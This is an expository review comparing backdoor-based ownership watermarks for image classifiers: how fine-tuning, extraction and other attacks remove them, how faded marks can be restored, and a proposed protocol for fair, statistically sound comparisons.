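No watermark in the study survived every attack. An attacker who doesn't know which method the owner used would care more whether a single attack removes them all. Lukas and colleagues say that transfer learning does so on CIFAR-10, although their table shows that DAWN survived it there. The logo, noise and frontier stitching marks did not.

No single attack removed all eleven marks on ImageNet. The researchers therefore combined transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains the model to be less certain of its answers. They report that this removed all eleven marks on both datasets and kept test accuracy high. The noise mark's survival on ImageNet gives an owner little security, since one more step was enough to remove it.

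#### What the thief pays

Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about 100 hours on one graphics processor, which cost about $43 at the hourly price of $0.43 that Lukas and colleagues used. Transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. They conclude that computing costs will hardly deter anyone, and criticise earlier papers for assuming that attackers have limited computing power.

The figures cover only processor time. On ImageNet, a successful extraction needed at least 500,000 images similar to the owner's, whether or not the thief started from an existing network. On CIFAR-10, about 5,000 were enough for transfer learning and 20,000 for retraining. A thief who has the weights can label these images for free, but a customer without them has to pay for every query and may attract attention by sending half a million.

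The thief steals a model mainly to avoid labelling the images, because the marked model's answers replace the correct labels. Saving $33 would be a poor reason to steal one. Qiu and colleagues left extraction out of their tests because they reasoned that such an attacker would rather build their own model. That reasoning is sound for somebody with a large labelled collection, but it doesn't cover a thief who has $10 and plenty of unlabelled photographs.

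## Restoring a mark after fine-tuning, and the cost of teaching wrong labels

The comparisons so far score a mark once, right after an attack, and count it as lost if the score is too low. But a low score doesn't prove that fine-tuning has erased everything the network learned from the key. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) weakened marks by fine-tuning, then restored some of them by training the models further on the owner's ordinary images without the key. The study covers logo and noise keys but not frontier stitching.

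### Bringing back a faded mark

Ngo and colleagues set aside 200 CIFAR-10 photographs for the key. They trained their models on 70% of the remaining training images, about 34,900, and kept the other 30% for fine-tuning. They made four kinds of key: photographs with text on them (a logo watermark), photographs with Gaussian noise, house numbers from another dataset, and photographs altered with the fast gradient sign method. The last kind looks like a frontier stitching key, but the network has to learn assigned labels instead of the correct ones. They labeled every key image "airplane" in one version of the experiment and varied the labels in another.

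The experiments used two networks: ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and repeatedly relates each patch to all the others. The simplest of the five embedding methods, which follows Adi and colleagues, mixes the key into the training data. The other four change the training to make the mark more durable. For example, EWE makes the network process key images and ordinary images in similar ways, while APP trains it to keep the mark even if its weights shift slightly in the direction that damages the mark most.

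With simple mixing and a single label, every mark started at 100% on both networks. Test accuracy on ResNet-18 stayed within half a point of the unmarked model's 87.86%. The marked transformers reached 78.4% to 79.5%, while the unmarked one reached 77.06%. A mark is unlikely to improve a classifier, so this gap probably reflects variation between training runs. EWE lowered test accuracy the most, to about 82% on ResNet-18.

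Fine-tuning lasted 50 passes at a learning rate of 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Ngo and colleagues plot the results as curves without listing the final scores. Marks faded under all five methods, and no method was consistently best. On ResNet-18, the noise mark's score jumped up and down between passes even at the lowest rate. Keys with one shared label usually lasted longer than keys with several, especially on the transformer. Owners of noise marks therefore face a trade-off, because varied labels protect better against false positives.

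The researchers then trained the faded models for 30 passes on the original training images.

| Key images | After fine-tuning at the lowest rate | After fine-tuning at higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Text (logo) | Little recovery, sometimes a further fall | Little recovery, sometimes a further fall |
| Noise | Recovery, in some cases to 100% | No clear trend, especially on the transformer |
| Fast gradient sign, assigned labels | Recovery | Recovery in some cases at the middle rate |
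| House numbers | Recovery | Recovery on ResNet-18, with large swings; clear on the transformer with APP |

### How far the weights have moved

Training on ordinary images can restore a mark even though they carry no information about the key labels. Ngo and colleagues' explanation is that the owner's training ends with weights that suit both the ordinary images and the key, and fine-tuning moves the weights away from that setting. If they haven't moved far, training on the original images brings them back towards it, which restores the mark.

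A model with only two weights, u and v, shows how retraining can restore a mark. Suppose the owner's training ends with both weights at zero, the loss on ordinary images is u², and the mark works as long as both weights stay within 0.3 of zero. Fine-tuning that moves them to (0.5, 0.2) destroys the mark. Retraining can reverse only changes that affect the loss on ordinary images, so it brings u back to zero and leaves v at 0.2, where the mark works again. If fine-tuning had moved the weights to (0.5, 0.6), retraining would stop at (0, 0.6) and the mark would stay lost.

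Ngo and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the loss on the key and traced the path of the weights across them. When retraining began, the path usually turned sharply, in most cases towards lower loss. These maps cover only ResNet-18 at the lowest learning rate, and compressing millions of weights into two dimensions distorts distances. They use the learning rate as a stand-in for how far the weights moved, so the relation between distance and recovery is a plausible explanation that they did not measure directly.

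The explanation fits their results on model extraction. Retraining didn't restore the mark in extracted copies, which start from their own random weights and were never near the owner's setting. The logo's poor recovery needs an additional explanation. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a photograph with text on it is otherwise an ordinary photograph. Retraining on clean cars labelled "automobile" may therefore also strengthen that answer for stamped cars, whereas house numbers have little in common with the training images.

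### What restoration is worth in a dispute

An owner who can only query the stolen model cannot restore the mark, because that requires retraining the model's weights. Ngo and colleagues propose two ways around this. One is to fine-tune the model on the original training images, if the suspect service lets customers do that. But this would give the training data to the suspected thief, who could use it to improve the stolen model or train a new one.

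Alternatively, an impartial expert could retrain the suspect model. The expert would need the weights, and could then compare them directly with the owner's. According to the researchers, restoration works when the weights have moved only a little. A direct comparison should also reveal the copy most easily in that case, so restoration might add evidence but would rarely be the only evidence.

Ngo and colleagues argue that the test is fair because only a previously marked model will regain a high score. They do not report retraining an unmarked model in the same way, and a court should not accept the argument without that control. The control matters more because the scores swing. Suppose an unmarked model has a 5% chance of passing each check, and the owner checks after every one of the 30 retraining passes. If the checks were independent, the model would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of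 passing at least once. The expert should fix the number of retraining passes in advance and check only at the end.

A thief can also fine-tune at a higher learning rate to make recovery less likely. The study doesn't report test accuracy for the fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show how much this would reduce their performance.

The same idea may help more with honest customers. Ngo and colleagues had a customer fine-tune on one batch of the owner's training images after every two batches of new images. On ResNet-18, this preserved noise and house-number marks better, and it helped EWE with every kind of key. On the transformer, it didn't help, and some marks faded faster.

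### Wrong labels as shortcuts

Restoring a mark keeps the key's wrong labels, which Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024) object to in *Reliable Model Watermarking*. A network trained to label a slightly altered picture of one class as another has to learn a shortcut between the two classes. An attacker who wants the model to make mistakes can look for that shortcut without knowing the key. This matters to an owner whose customers rely on the classifier for security.

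Zhu and colleagues marked ResNet-18 classifiers for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with their own method and four existing ones. They did not test the logo, noise or frontier stitching marks in their original form. Of the existing methods, EWE and the randomised smoothing method RS are the closest to a logo watermark because they use key images with a pattern. The margin-based watermark MBW uses mislabelled images without a pattern, and MEA-Defender combines images from two classes. The attacker could change up to 200 pixels with one pattern for all images, or up to 50 pixels chosen separately for each image. Both limits are below 0.5% of the image.

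| Model | Test accuracy | Attack success, one pattern | Attack success, separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| EWE | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| RS | 97.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| MBW | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Generated images, correct labels | 98.0% | 2.5% | 21.2% |

When the attacker targeted the key label, starting from the class used to make the key, the success rate rose from 8.4% on unmarked models to 80.8% with EWE and 75.2% with RS. These increases are too large to dismiss as variation between runs. With EWE, even untargeted attacks tended to end at the key label, which is good evidence that they were exploiting the watermark.

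It is unclear how much of this applies to an ordinary logo, because both methods add training to make the mark durable, and that may widen the shortcut. However, a measurement by Qiu and colleagues suggests that a simpler mark has the same weakness. They marked a CIFAR-10 classifier with a patch of 6 by 6 random pixels, which works like a small logo, then added noise to images until the model was about to change its answer. The patch influenced the model's answer much more strongly than the subject of the picture did. Stamped images kept the planted label up to an average noise level of 0.357, while ordinary images kept their label only up to 0.067.

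Qiu and colleagues reduced the tolerance for the patch to 0.036 while keeping the wrong label, by also training on images with slightly altered patches and correct labels. This taught the network to respond only to the exact patch. Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that any method based on misclassification is fundamentally flawed is therefore too strong. Qiu and colleagues didn't run Zhu's attacks on their network, but a much narrower shortcut should be harder to find.

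#### Lost accuracy and survival in copies

The low accuracy of MBW and MEA-Defender is weaker evidence against wrong labels. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (*Class-feature Watermark*, 2025) also found losses of more than ten points on CIFAR-10, but they attribute these to MBW's incompatibility with data augmentation (training on varied versions of each image) and MEA-Defender's complicated loss function. When they fine-tuned an MBW model with augmentation, its accuracy rose from 73.77% to 82.50%. In the same study, a simple blended pattern with a wrong label hardly reduced accuracy.

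Zhu and colleagues have better evidence that some marks survive model extraction because they damage the original model. They first took unaltered images from one CIFAR-100 class, labeled them as another, and trained the model on them very often. The mark passed easily to extracted copies because the owner's model had started to mislabel ordinary images of that class, and the thief copied those mistakes. Overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, since each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100. Lukas and colleagues saw similar damage when a logo made a model unlearn a whole class.

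The two published marks that survived extraction best on CIFAR-10 were MBW and MEA-Defender. When every image that the marked model misclassified was removed from the thief's queries, MBW's watermark accuracy in the copies fell from 78.6% to 53.4%, and MEA-Defender's from 87.8% to 30.4%. The model's ordinary mistakes had therefore carried much of the mark into the copies. An owner who sees a wrong-label mark survive extraction should check the model's accuracy on each class before treating the mark's survival as a success.

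Wrong labels also help an attacker locate a mark. Xiao and colleagues note that the decision boundary has to pass between the original picture and its altered, relabelled version. Their attacker holds the stolen weights and 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, and disturbs those parts of the boundary by training on strongly altered images with random labels. This cut EWE's watermark success by 91.25% and test accuracy by only 0.54%. Correct labels don't protect a mark against this kind of attack, since the adaptive fine-tuning of Lee and colleagues also ruined frontier stitching, which uses correct labels.

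### Generated key images and frontier stitching

Like frontier stitching, the alternative from Zhu and colleagues uses difficult images with correct labels, but the images are new. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, generates an image of a chosen class while the owner steers it towards versions that fool a classifier. The result can differ from ordinary images in shape or composition and still look natural, because it isn't made by changing each pixel of a photograph within a limit.

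Zhu and colleagues reject ordinary adversarial examples as keys because they consider them easy to detect or highly fragile. They didn't test frontier stitching, which held up better in Namba and Sakuma's cleaning test than that objection suggests. But generated images have an advantage against an operator who filters out unusual queries, scoring at least 91.8% after filtering on all three datasets tested.

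Their check also guards against mistaking a generally robust model for a copy. The owner sends a second set of generated images that the marked model still gets wrong, and subtracts the accuracy on this set from the accuracy on the key:

score = accuracy on key images − accuracy on control images

If an innocent model labels 80% of both the key images and the controls correctly, its score is zero, although Le Merrer and colleagues' rule would flag it. Unmarked models scored −1%, 0.2% and 0% on the three datasets. Zhu and colleagues don't report a score for an adversarially trained unmarked model, which would be the hardest test. A dishonest owner could also choose key images that are easy and controls that every model gets wrong, so a judge would need to try both sets on independent models.

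In the removal tests, the new mark scored 87.4% on CIFAR-10 after pruning and fine-tuning, and 88.0% after extraction. On Imagenette, extraction reduced it to 68.0%. Fine-tuning on adversarial examples did more damage, lowering the CIFAR-10 score to 55.7%. Because the score is a difference, it also falls if the attacked model gets better at the control images, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning erased the key from the model.

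The good extraction results come from both the images and the training. The owner trains the model to be easier to imitate, partly by making its class probabilities less extreme. For example, dividing the raw outputs 4, 1 and 0 by two changes the probabilities from 94%, 5% and 2% to 74%, 16% and 10%. A thief who trains on these probabilities learns more about how the model ranks the wrong classes, but one who uses only the labels gains nothing from the change. One could separate the effect of the images from that of the training by embedding a frontier stitching key with the same training.

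The table of attacks supports the claim that an owner can add a mark without adding a shortcut. Attacks that altered each image separately fooled the model marked with generated key images less often than the unmarked model. The study did not test whether the same holds for frontier stitching.

### Transformers and other newer networks

Most comparisons of the three marks use convolutional designs from 2016 or earlier, so the transformer results of Ngo and colleagues are especially useful. They also extracted copies of both networks, using the owner's training images and only the labels that the marked model returned. The table shows the copies' watermark accuracy when every key image was labeled "airplane".

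| Key images | ResNet-18, simple mixing | ResNet-18, EWE | ViT-S, simple mixing | ViT-S, APP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (logo) | 1.5% | 8.5% | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| Noise | 0% | 65.5% | 4.5% | 47.0% |
| Fast gradient sign, assigned labels | 19.5% | 65.0% | 26.5% | 73.5% |

With simple mixing, the logo and noise marks almost vanished from copies of either network. The embedding method made a large difference for noise but very little for the logo. The study doesn't give an unmarked transformer's score on the same key, so it is hard to say whether 47% on the transformer is evidence of copying. That score would fall just short of Lukas and colleagues' threshold for noise on CIFAR-10, though they used other networks and very strong noise. The transformer was also less accurate than ResNet-18. Transformers usually need either much more training data than 34,900 small photographs or pretraining on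 a larger collection, so a stronger one might retain marks differently.

Qiu and colleagues embedded all three marks in EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network, and in two older networks. Each key had 100 images, and every mark reached 100% accuracy on its key. The table gives test accuracy.

| Mark | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | EfficientNet-B3, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.16% | 75.87% | 53.90% |
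| Logo | 92.86% | 74.32% | 53.06% |
| Noise | 92.42% | 73.85% | 52.06% |
| Frontier stitching | 92.80% | 75.62% | 53.61% |

Frontier stitching lowered accuracy by less than half a point on every network, a far smaller drop than in Chen and colleagues' re-test. Noise appears to lower accuracy the most, but the paper lists the same accuracies for noise and for IBM's unrelated images on the first two networks, which may be a copying error.

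They attacked the three marks only on VGG16, using three methods that rely on a reconstructed substitute for the key. The next table shows the average watermark accuracy over three runs, with test accuracy in brackets.

| Mark | Dehydra | MOTH | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 4.0% (92.2%) | 6.3% (92.6%) | 16.7% (92.4%) |
| Noise | 3.7% (92.3%) | 22.0% (92.0%) | 4.0% (91.9%) |
| Frontier stitching | 9.0% (92.0%) | 5.3% (89.9%) | 32.0% (81.0%) |

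*Neural Dehydration* (2023), which introduced Dehydra, gives thresholds measured on 20 unmarked models. For CIFAR-10 they are 10.4% for the logo and 47.0% for noise, close to those of Lukas and colleagues. By these thresholds, all three attacks removed the noise mark, but the logo would on average still pass after FeatureRE. Removing the stitched mark with FeatureRE also lowered that model's accuracy by almost 12 points.

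The scores of 5.3% and 9.0% for frontier stitching are strangely low, since the original model matches half of a standard key before it is marked. Qiu and colleagues say they followed the settings in the original papers. If so, the attacks not only erased the mark but also pushed the model towards wrong answers on the key images.

Two other recent studies tested logo and noise marks, but not frontier stitching or transformers. *DeepTracer* embedded both marks in a CIFAR-10 classifier with at least 99.2% success and no loss of test accuracy. *ChainMarks* tested them on two residual networks and ran each experiment 20 times. Fine-tuning all the layers removed the logo mark on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not the noise mark, while transfer learning removed both marks on both datasets. The averages after the attacks are less trustworthy, because the test accuracy of the noise-marked CIFAR-100 models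 rose from 67.8% before the attacks to 73% afterwards.

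## Why the studies disagree and what a fair comparison requires

Two studies attacked the same three watermarks on CIFAR-10 with ten epochs of training on about 5,000 of its images, but their rankings were almost opposite. In Namba and Sakuma's test, which pruned the model first, frontier stitching kept 86% of its key answers, the logo 57% and noise 7%. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their models, noise kept 99%, the logo 25% and frontier stitching 24%. Both results could be correct, because the experiments differ in much more than the attack.

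### The designs side by side

The table covers five experiments. Noise strength and ε are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| | Le Merrer and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Lukas and colleagues | Ngo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | Frontier stitching | All three | All three | All three | Logo, noise |
| Datasets | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | MNIST, GTSRB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
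| Networks | CNN, MLP, IRNN | LeNet-5, VGG-16 | LeNet-5, ResNet-56, EfficientNetV2-S | Wide ResNet, ResNet-50 | ResNet-18, ViT-S |
| Key images | 20 or 100 | 100 | 100 for frontier stitching, about 5,000 for logo and noise on CIFAR-10 | 100 | 200 |
| Pattern | ε mostly 0.25 | "TEST" logo, noise about 0.07, ε probably 0.1 | No figures in the main paper | Square over 6% or 25% of a CIFAR-10 picture, noise 0.4 or 1.0, ε 0.1 to 0.25 | No figures in the main paper |
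| Attacker's images | 1,000 test images | A tenth of the training set | Half the test set, plus pictures from another dataset | A third of the training set, or all of it unlabelled for extraction | About 14,900 training images |
| Accuracy the attacker may lose | Down to 95% | No limit | 5 points | 5 points | No limit |
| Decision threshold | At most 41 errors in 100 | No value | 10% to 80% | Measured at 5% false positives | None |
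| Repeated runs | About 30 keys per network | One figure per mark | One model per mark and dataset | 100 keys on 20 or 30 unmarked models, for the thresholds | One curve per setting |
| Run by | Inventors of frontier stitching | Inventors of a rival mark | Outside team | Outside team | Team including the inventors of ROWBACK, one of the five embedding methods tested |

Two of these entries are worked out from reported results. Sun and colleagues don't state how strong their noise was, but it changed CIFAR-10 pictures by a mean squared error of 298.96, which gives a strength of √298.96 / 255 ≈ 0.068. Lee and colleagues' logo and noise scores on CIFAR-10 are all multiples of 0.02%, which fits a key of 5,000 images, the size of one class. Their frontier stitching scores are whole percentages, which fits a key of 100 images.

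### Where the differences come from

Sun and colleagues' LeNet-5 matched only 25% of its noise key before any attack, while Lee and colleagues' matched 100%, so LeNet-5 can learn a noise watermark. Lee and colleagues' network had an easier dataset, MNIST instead of Fashion-MNIST, and a far larger key. The key must have contained more than 1,000 images, because one of the network's noise scores after an attack was 0.09%. Sun and colleagues' network had much less to learn from if it was trained on just 100 noisy images, with noise as faint as 0.07.

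Results for frontier stitching also disagree. After Le Merrer and colleagues' overwriting attack on MNIST, the owner could still recognise every mark in two of three networks, but Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning cut the mark to 24% on CIFAR-10. The harder dataset can't be the main cause, because their fine-tuning also cut the mark to 35% on MNIST. The attacks differ more than the datasets do. Overwriting trained the model on perturbed digits with correct labels, which is close to what the owner had done. For MNIST, Lee and colleagues trained it on ordinary digits and on clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST, with a learning rate 20 times the one they used on CIFAR-10.

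The pictures added from another dataset may also help explain the reversed order on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues included them to protect test accuracy and labelled them with the marked model's own answers, so they partly train the model to keep behaving as before. The added pictures clearly protected the mark when the researchers used knowledge of the method to attack IBM's unrelated images on traffic signs. Watermark accuracy stayed at 99.8% with the pictures and fell to 0% without them, with no loss of test accuracy. It is unknown whether they also kept noise at 99% on CIFAR-10. Namba and Sakuma used no such pictures, but they also pruned first and used a smaller network, and nobody has varied these choices one at a time.

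In Lee and colleagues' test, all three watermarks stayed at 100% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary pruning, while Namba and Sakuma's attack nearly erased the noise watermark. This conflict is simpler to explain, because Lee and colleagues left almost all of the network unpruned. They pruned only fully connected layers, of which a ResNet has just one, at the very end, and they didn't retrain afterwards.

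Some results do not depend on such choices. Lee and colleagues' extraction attack on CIFAR-10 left the logo at 2%, noise at 4% and frontier stitching at 8%. Lukas and colleagues also removed all three marks on CIFAR-10 by retraining, using a different network and different data.

### Raw scores against measured thresholds

After Sun and colleagues cleaned the queries to VGG-16, the logo mark scored 15% and the noise mark 16%. Lukas and colleagues measured thresholds on CIFAR-10 of 7.2% for logos and 48.7% for noise. By those thresholds, an owner could still recognise the copy from the logo mark but not from the noise mark, even though the scores are almost the same. The next table compares more CIFAR-10 scores with the same thresholds.

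| Attack | Logo (threshold 7.2%) | Noise (48.7%) | Frontier stitching (53.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, Sun and colleagues | 15%, above | 16%, below | 35%, below |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues | 25%, above | 99%, above | 24%, below |
| Adaptive fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues | 27%, above | 4%, below | 12%, below |
| Extraction, Lee and colleagues | 2%, below | 4%, below | 8%, below |

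After ordinary fine-tuning, the logo and frontier stitching were only one point apart but received opposite verdicts. The choice of threshold also changes how successful an attack appears overall. Lee and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning succeeded against 19 of their 55 marked models with a threshold of 10%, and against 36 with a threshold of 80%.

These verdicts are unreliable, though, because the thresholds come from other networks and other keys. Lukas and colleagues' noise had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, about six times the 0.07 that Sun and colleagues used. Under the weaker noise, an unmarked model would probably still recognise most of the pictures. The right threshold for Sun and colleagues' key could then be well below 48.7%, perhaps even below 16%, which would reverse the verdict on their noise mark.

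The conclusion about the logo is somewhat firmer because a small word covers less of a picture than a white square does. However, Lukas and colleagues measured the thresholds on unmarked models without a cleaner, so those models received the key images intact.

### How far one score can be trusted

Part of the uncertainty in a watermark accuracy comes from the limited number of key images. If the images behave like independent draws from a large pool, the standard error is

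SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of matches and n the number of key images. With 100 images and a score of 50%, this is √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. Another key of the same kind would then usually score between 40% and 60% on the same model. At a score of 15% the standard error is 3.6 points. It falls to 0.7 points for a key of 5,000 images that scores 50%, and rises to 11 points for a key of 20.

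Two scores near 50% from separate 100-image keys must differ by about 14 percentage points before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Many of the gaps between watermarks in the published tables are smaller than that.

This formula treats the trained model as fixed, so it accounts only for variation from the choice of pictures. If the owner retrains the network with other starting weights or a different order of training images, the decision boundary and the mark come out slightly different. The attack is also a training run with its own random choices. A larger key makes the measurement of one model more precise, but it doesn't show how a retrained model would perform.

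Le Merrer and colleagues' repeated markings give an idea of the size of this effect. After they pruned 85% of the CNN's weights, it got 34 of 100 key images wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 between markings. The formula predicts 4.7. If the two sources of variation are independent, the part that the formula misses is

√(9.3² − 4.7²) ≈ 8

or eight points, and it would still be eight points with a key of 10,000 images. After overwriting, by contrast, the CNN's errors had a standard deviation of 3.6, and the formula predicts 3.8. The extra variation can therefore be large or absent, and a single run gives no hint of which. These markings all started from the same trained CNN, so even the 9.3 leaves out differences between original networks.

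### A protocol for comparing the marks

#### Confirm the embedding

Before any attack, each marked model should match nearly all of its key, and far more of it than unmarked models do. Three of the six starting scores in Sun and colleagues' comparison of the older marks clearly fail this test: the logo at 69% and noise at 25% on LeNet-5, and frontier stitching at 51% on VGG-16. Lee and colleagues tested the entangled watermark EWE, which started at 15.5% on CIFAR-10, so its fall to 4.6% after fine-tuning is not informative. They call the starting scores too low for an ownership claim.

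If a watermark fails to embed, the researchers should try again with more training or a larger key, and report the failures. A watermark that embeds in only half of the attempts has a practical drawback that readers would miss if the paper covered only the successes.

#### Set thresholds at the same false-positive rate

Each mark needs its own threshold, set so that the risk of accusing an honest developer is the same for every mark. Researchers can fix that risk at 5%, or preferably 1%, find the threshold that produces it for each mark, and then compare how often each owner recognises a stolen copy.

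An owner can calculate the chance of a lucky match, instead of measuring it, only when the key labels are random. *DAWN* (2019), which introduced a watermark made from deliberately wrong answers to a few of the customers' queries, applies the binomial formula to such a key. With about 50 key images, an owner could treat a suspect model as a copy even if it misses more than half of them, and still rule out a lucky match. The paper adds that this holds only if the labels stay random. For a logo or noise key with one shared label, or a stitched key with correct labels, the owner has to measure scores instead.

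The unmarked models should differ in more than their starting weights. *DeepTracer* tested its key on unmarked CIFAR-10 models trained with several recipes. Models trained with MixUp, which blends pairs of training pictures, matched 0.31% of the key. Models trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, matched 4.50%. Both scores are far below *DeepTracer*'s 20% threshold, but an ordinary choice of recipe changed the score more than tenfold.

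For frontier stitching, adversarial training is the important training method to test. Adding one adversarially trained model to a pool of 30 would barely change a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, because one false positive among 31 models is only 3.2%. It would be better to measure the false-positive rate separately for each group of models and set the threshold for the group with the highest rate.

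The pool of unmarked models also has to be large. If none of 30 models passes, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 9.5% (with 95% confidence). Bringing that limit below 5% takes about 60 models with no passes. Testing each model with 100 keys helps less than it seems to, because the scores still come from the same 30 models.

Finally, the keys must come from a fixed random procedure, because a threshold measured on honestly generated keys doesn't protect developers against the hand-picked keys in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. That paper argues that such keys will keep working unless somebody can prevent transferable adversarial examples.

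#### Run every attack on every mark

Sun and colleagues tested fine-tuning and pruning only on their own watermark, so those tests don't help compare it with others. An incomplete set of attacks favours any watermark whose weak point it doesn't test.

A fair comparison also needs to test each mark with an adaptive attack of comparable quality. Lee and colleagues trained an autoencoder to make imitation key images that resembled the real ones and triggered a chosen label. It produced convincing noise but poor logos, and they blame this for the cases in which the adaptive attack harmed the logo mark less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Researchers can check for a weak attack by training against the imitations alone and measuring how many of the model's answers to the real key images change. If hardly any do, the attack needs improvement before a mark's survival counts as evidence of robustness.

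The strength of the attack also matters. Molloy and colleagues reported that their marks were robust to fine-tuning, while Lee and colleagues, who chose their learning rates after trial runs, cut the logo to 0.4% on traffic signs. A comparison should try several learning rates and report the one that damages the watermark most while leaving the model useful.

#### Attack unmarked models too

An attack can change an unmarked model's score on the key, so a threshold measured before the attack may no longer fit. The control is to put unmarked models through the same steps, which means sending them the key through the same cleaner when the attack cleans queries, and training them on the same images for the same number of passes when the attack is fine-tuning.

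Extraction needs a slightly different control, a new network trained on an unmarked model's answers. If the copy of the marked model scores 60% and this control scores 58%, the mark has hardly passed into the copy, even if 60% is above the detection threshold.

#### Tune every method equally

Chen and colleagues, Namba and Sakuma, and Sun and colleagues each compared existing marks with one that some or all of the team had developed, and each comparison favoured the team's own mark. Lee and colleagues had no mark of their own. In their ordinary fine-tuning test on CIFAR-10, DeepSigns fell to 8% and Namba and Sakuma's exponential weighting fell to 1%.

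Developers can give their own method an advantage without acting in bad faith. They know which settings suit it and usually spend months finding them, then run a rival's code with its default settings. Using identical settings for all the marks, as Sun and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem, because a stitched key may need many more training steps than a logo. It would be fairer to give each mark the same number of trial runs, choose its settings on separate models, and only then start the attacks. Asking the inventors to check the implementation would catch some of the remaining errors.

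Key size is part of the tuning. Comparing a logo key of 5,000 images with a stitched key of 100 is unfair because the network gets far more training on the logo key. Reports should list the number of key images used in training separately from the number sent in a check, because an owner using a logo watermark can train on thousands of stamped images and still check with a hundred.

#### Fix the accuracy the attacker may lose

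Whether a watermark counts as broken can depend on how much accuracy the model is allowed to lose in the attack. On CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning reduced both the logo and frontier stitching watermarks to 13%, but Lee and colleagues don't count either attack as successful because the models had lost more than five points of test accuracy.

Le Merrer and colleagues' compression test is another close case. Marking the MLP with 100 key images cost 0.8 points on average, which leaves it at about 97.6%. Compressing 75% of its weights by singular value decomposition brought it to 95.3%, and the owner then recognised only 8% of the marks. With a floor of 95%, this attack succeeds. If the thief may lose at most two points, it fails. (The 0.8 points also show that most of the MLP's drop to 95.1% after light pruning came from the pruning and not from the mark.)

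A five-point loss of accuracy matters more for some models than for others. On MNIST, it raises a classifier's error rate about sixfold, from roughly 1% to 6%. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet already misclassifies a quarter of the images, so the same loss adds only a fifth to its errors. Researchers could avoid a single cut-off by reporting how much of the watermark remains when the thief gives up one, two and five points of accuracy, measured from the marked model.

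#### Repeat on several datasets, networks and seeds

Lukas and colleagues found that robustness on CIFAR-10 didn't imply robustness on ImageNet, or the reverse, and recommend testing on at least one small dataset, one with large images and one with many classes. A fair comparison should also vary the networks and include at least one unlike the rest, as the IRNN was in Le Merrer and colleagues' tests.

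Each combination needs to be run several times, with new random seeds for the original training, the key, the embedding and the attack. With a standard deviation of 9.3 points between runs, the average of five runs has a standard error of about four points, and the average of ten about three. The paper should also report the worst run, because an owner depends on the result for a single model.

Researchers can afford to train 60 unmarked models on a small dataset. Lukas and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 in about an hour, so at their price of $0.43 an hour, 60 would cost about $26. Adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long, so another 60 models trained that way would cost between about $77 and $774. On ImageNet, 60 ordinary models would cost about $2,600 and 60 adversarially trained ones at least three times that, so a research group might have to train fewer models and accept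 a less certain threshold.
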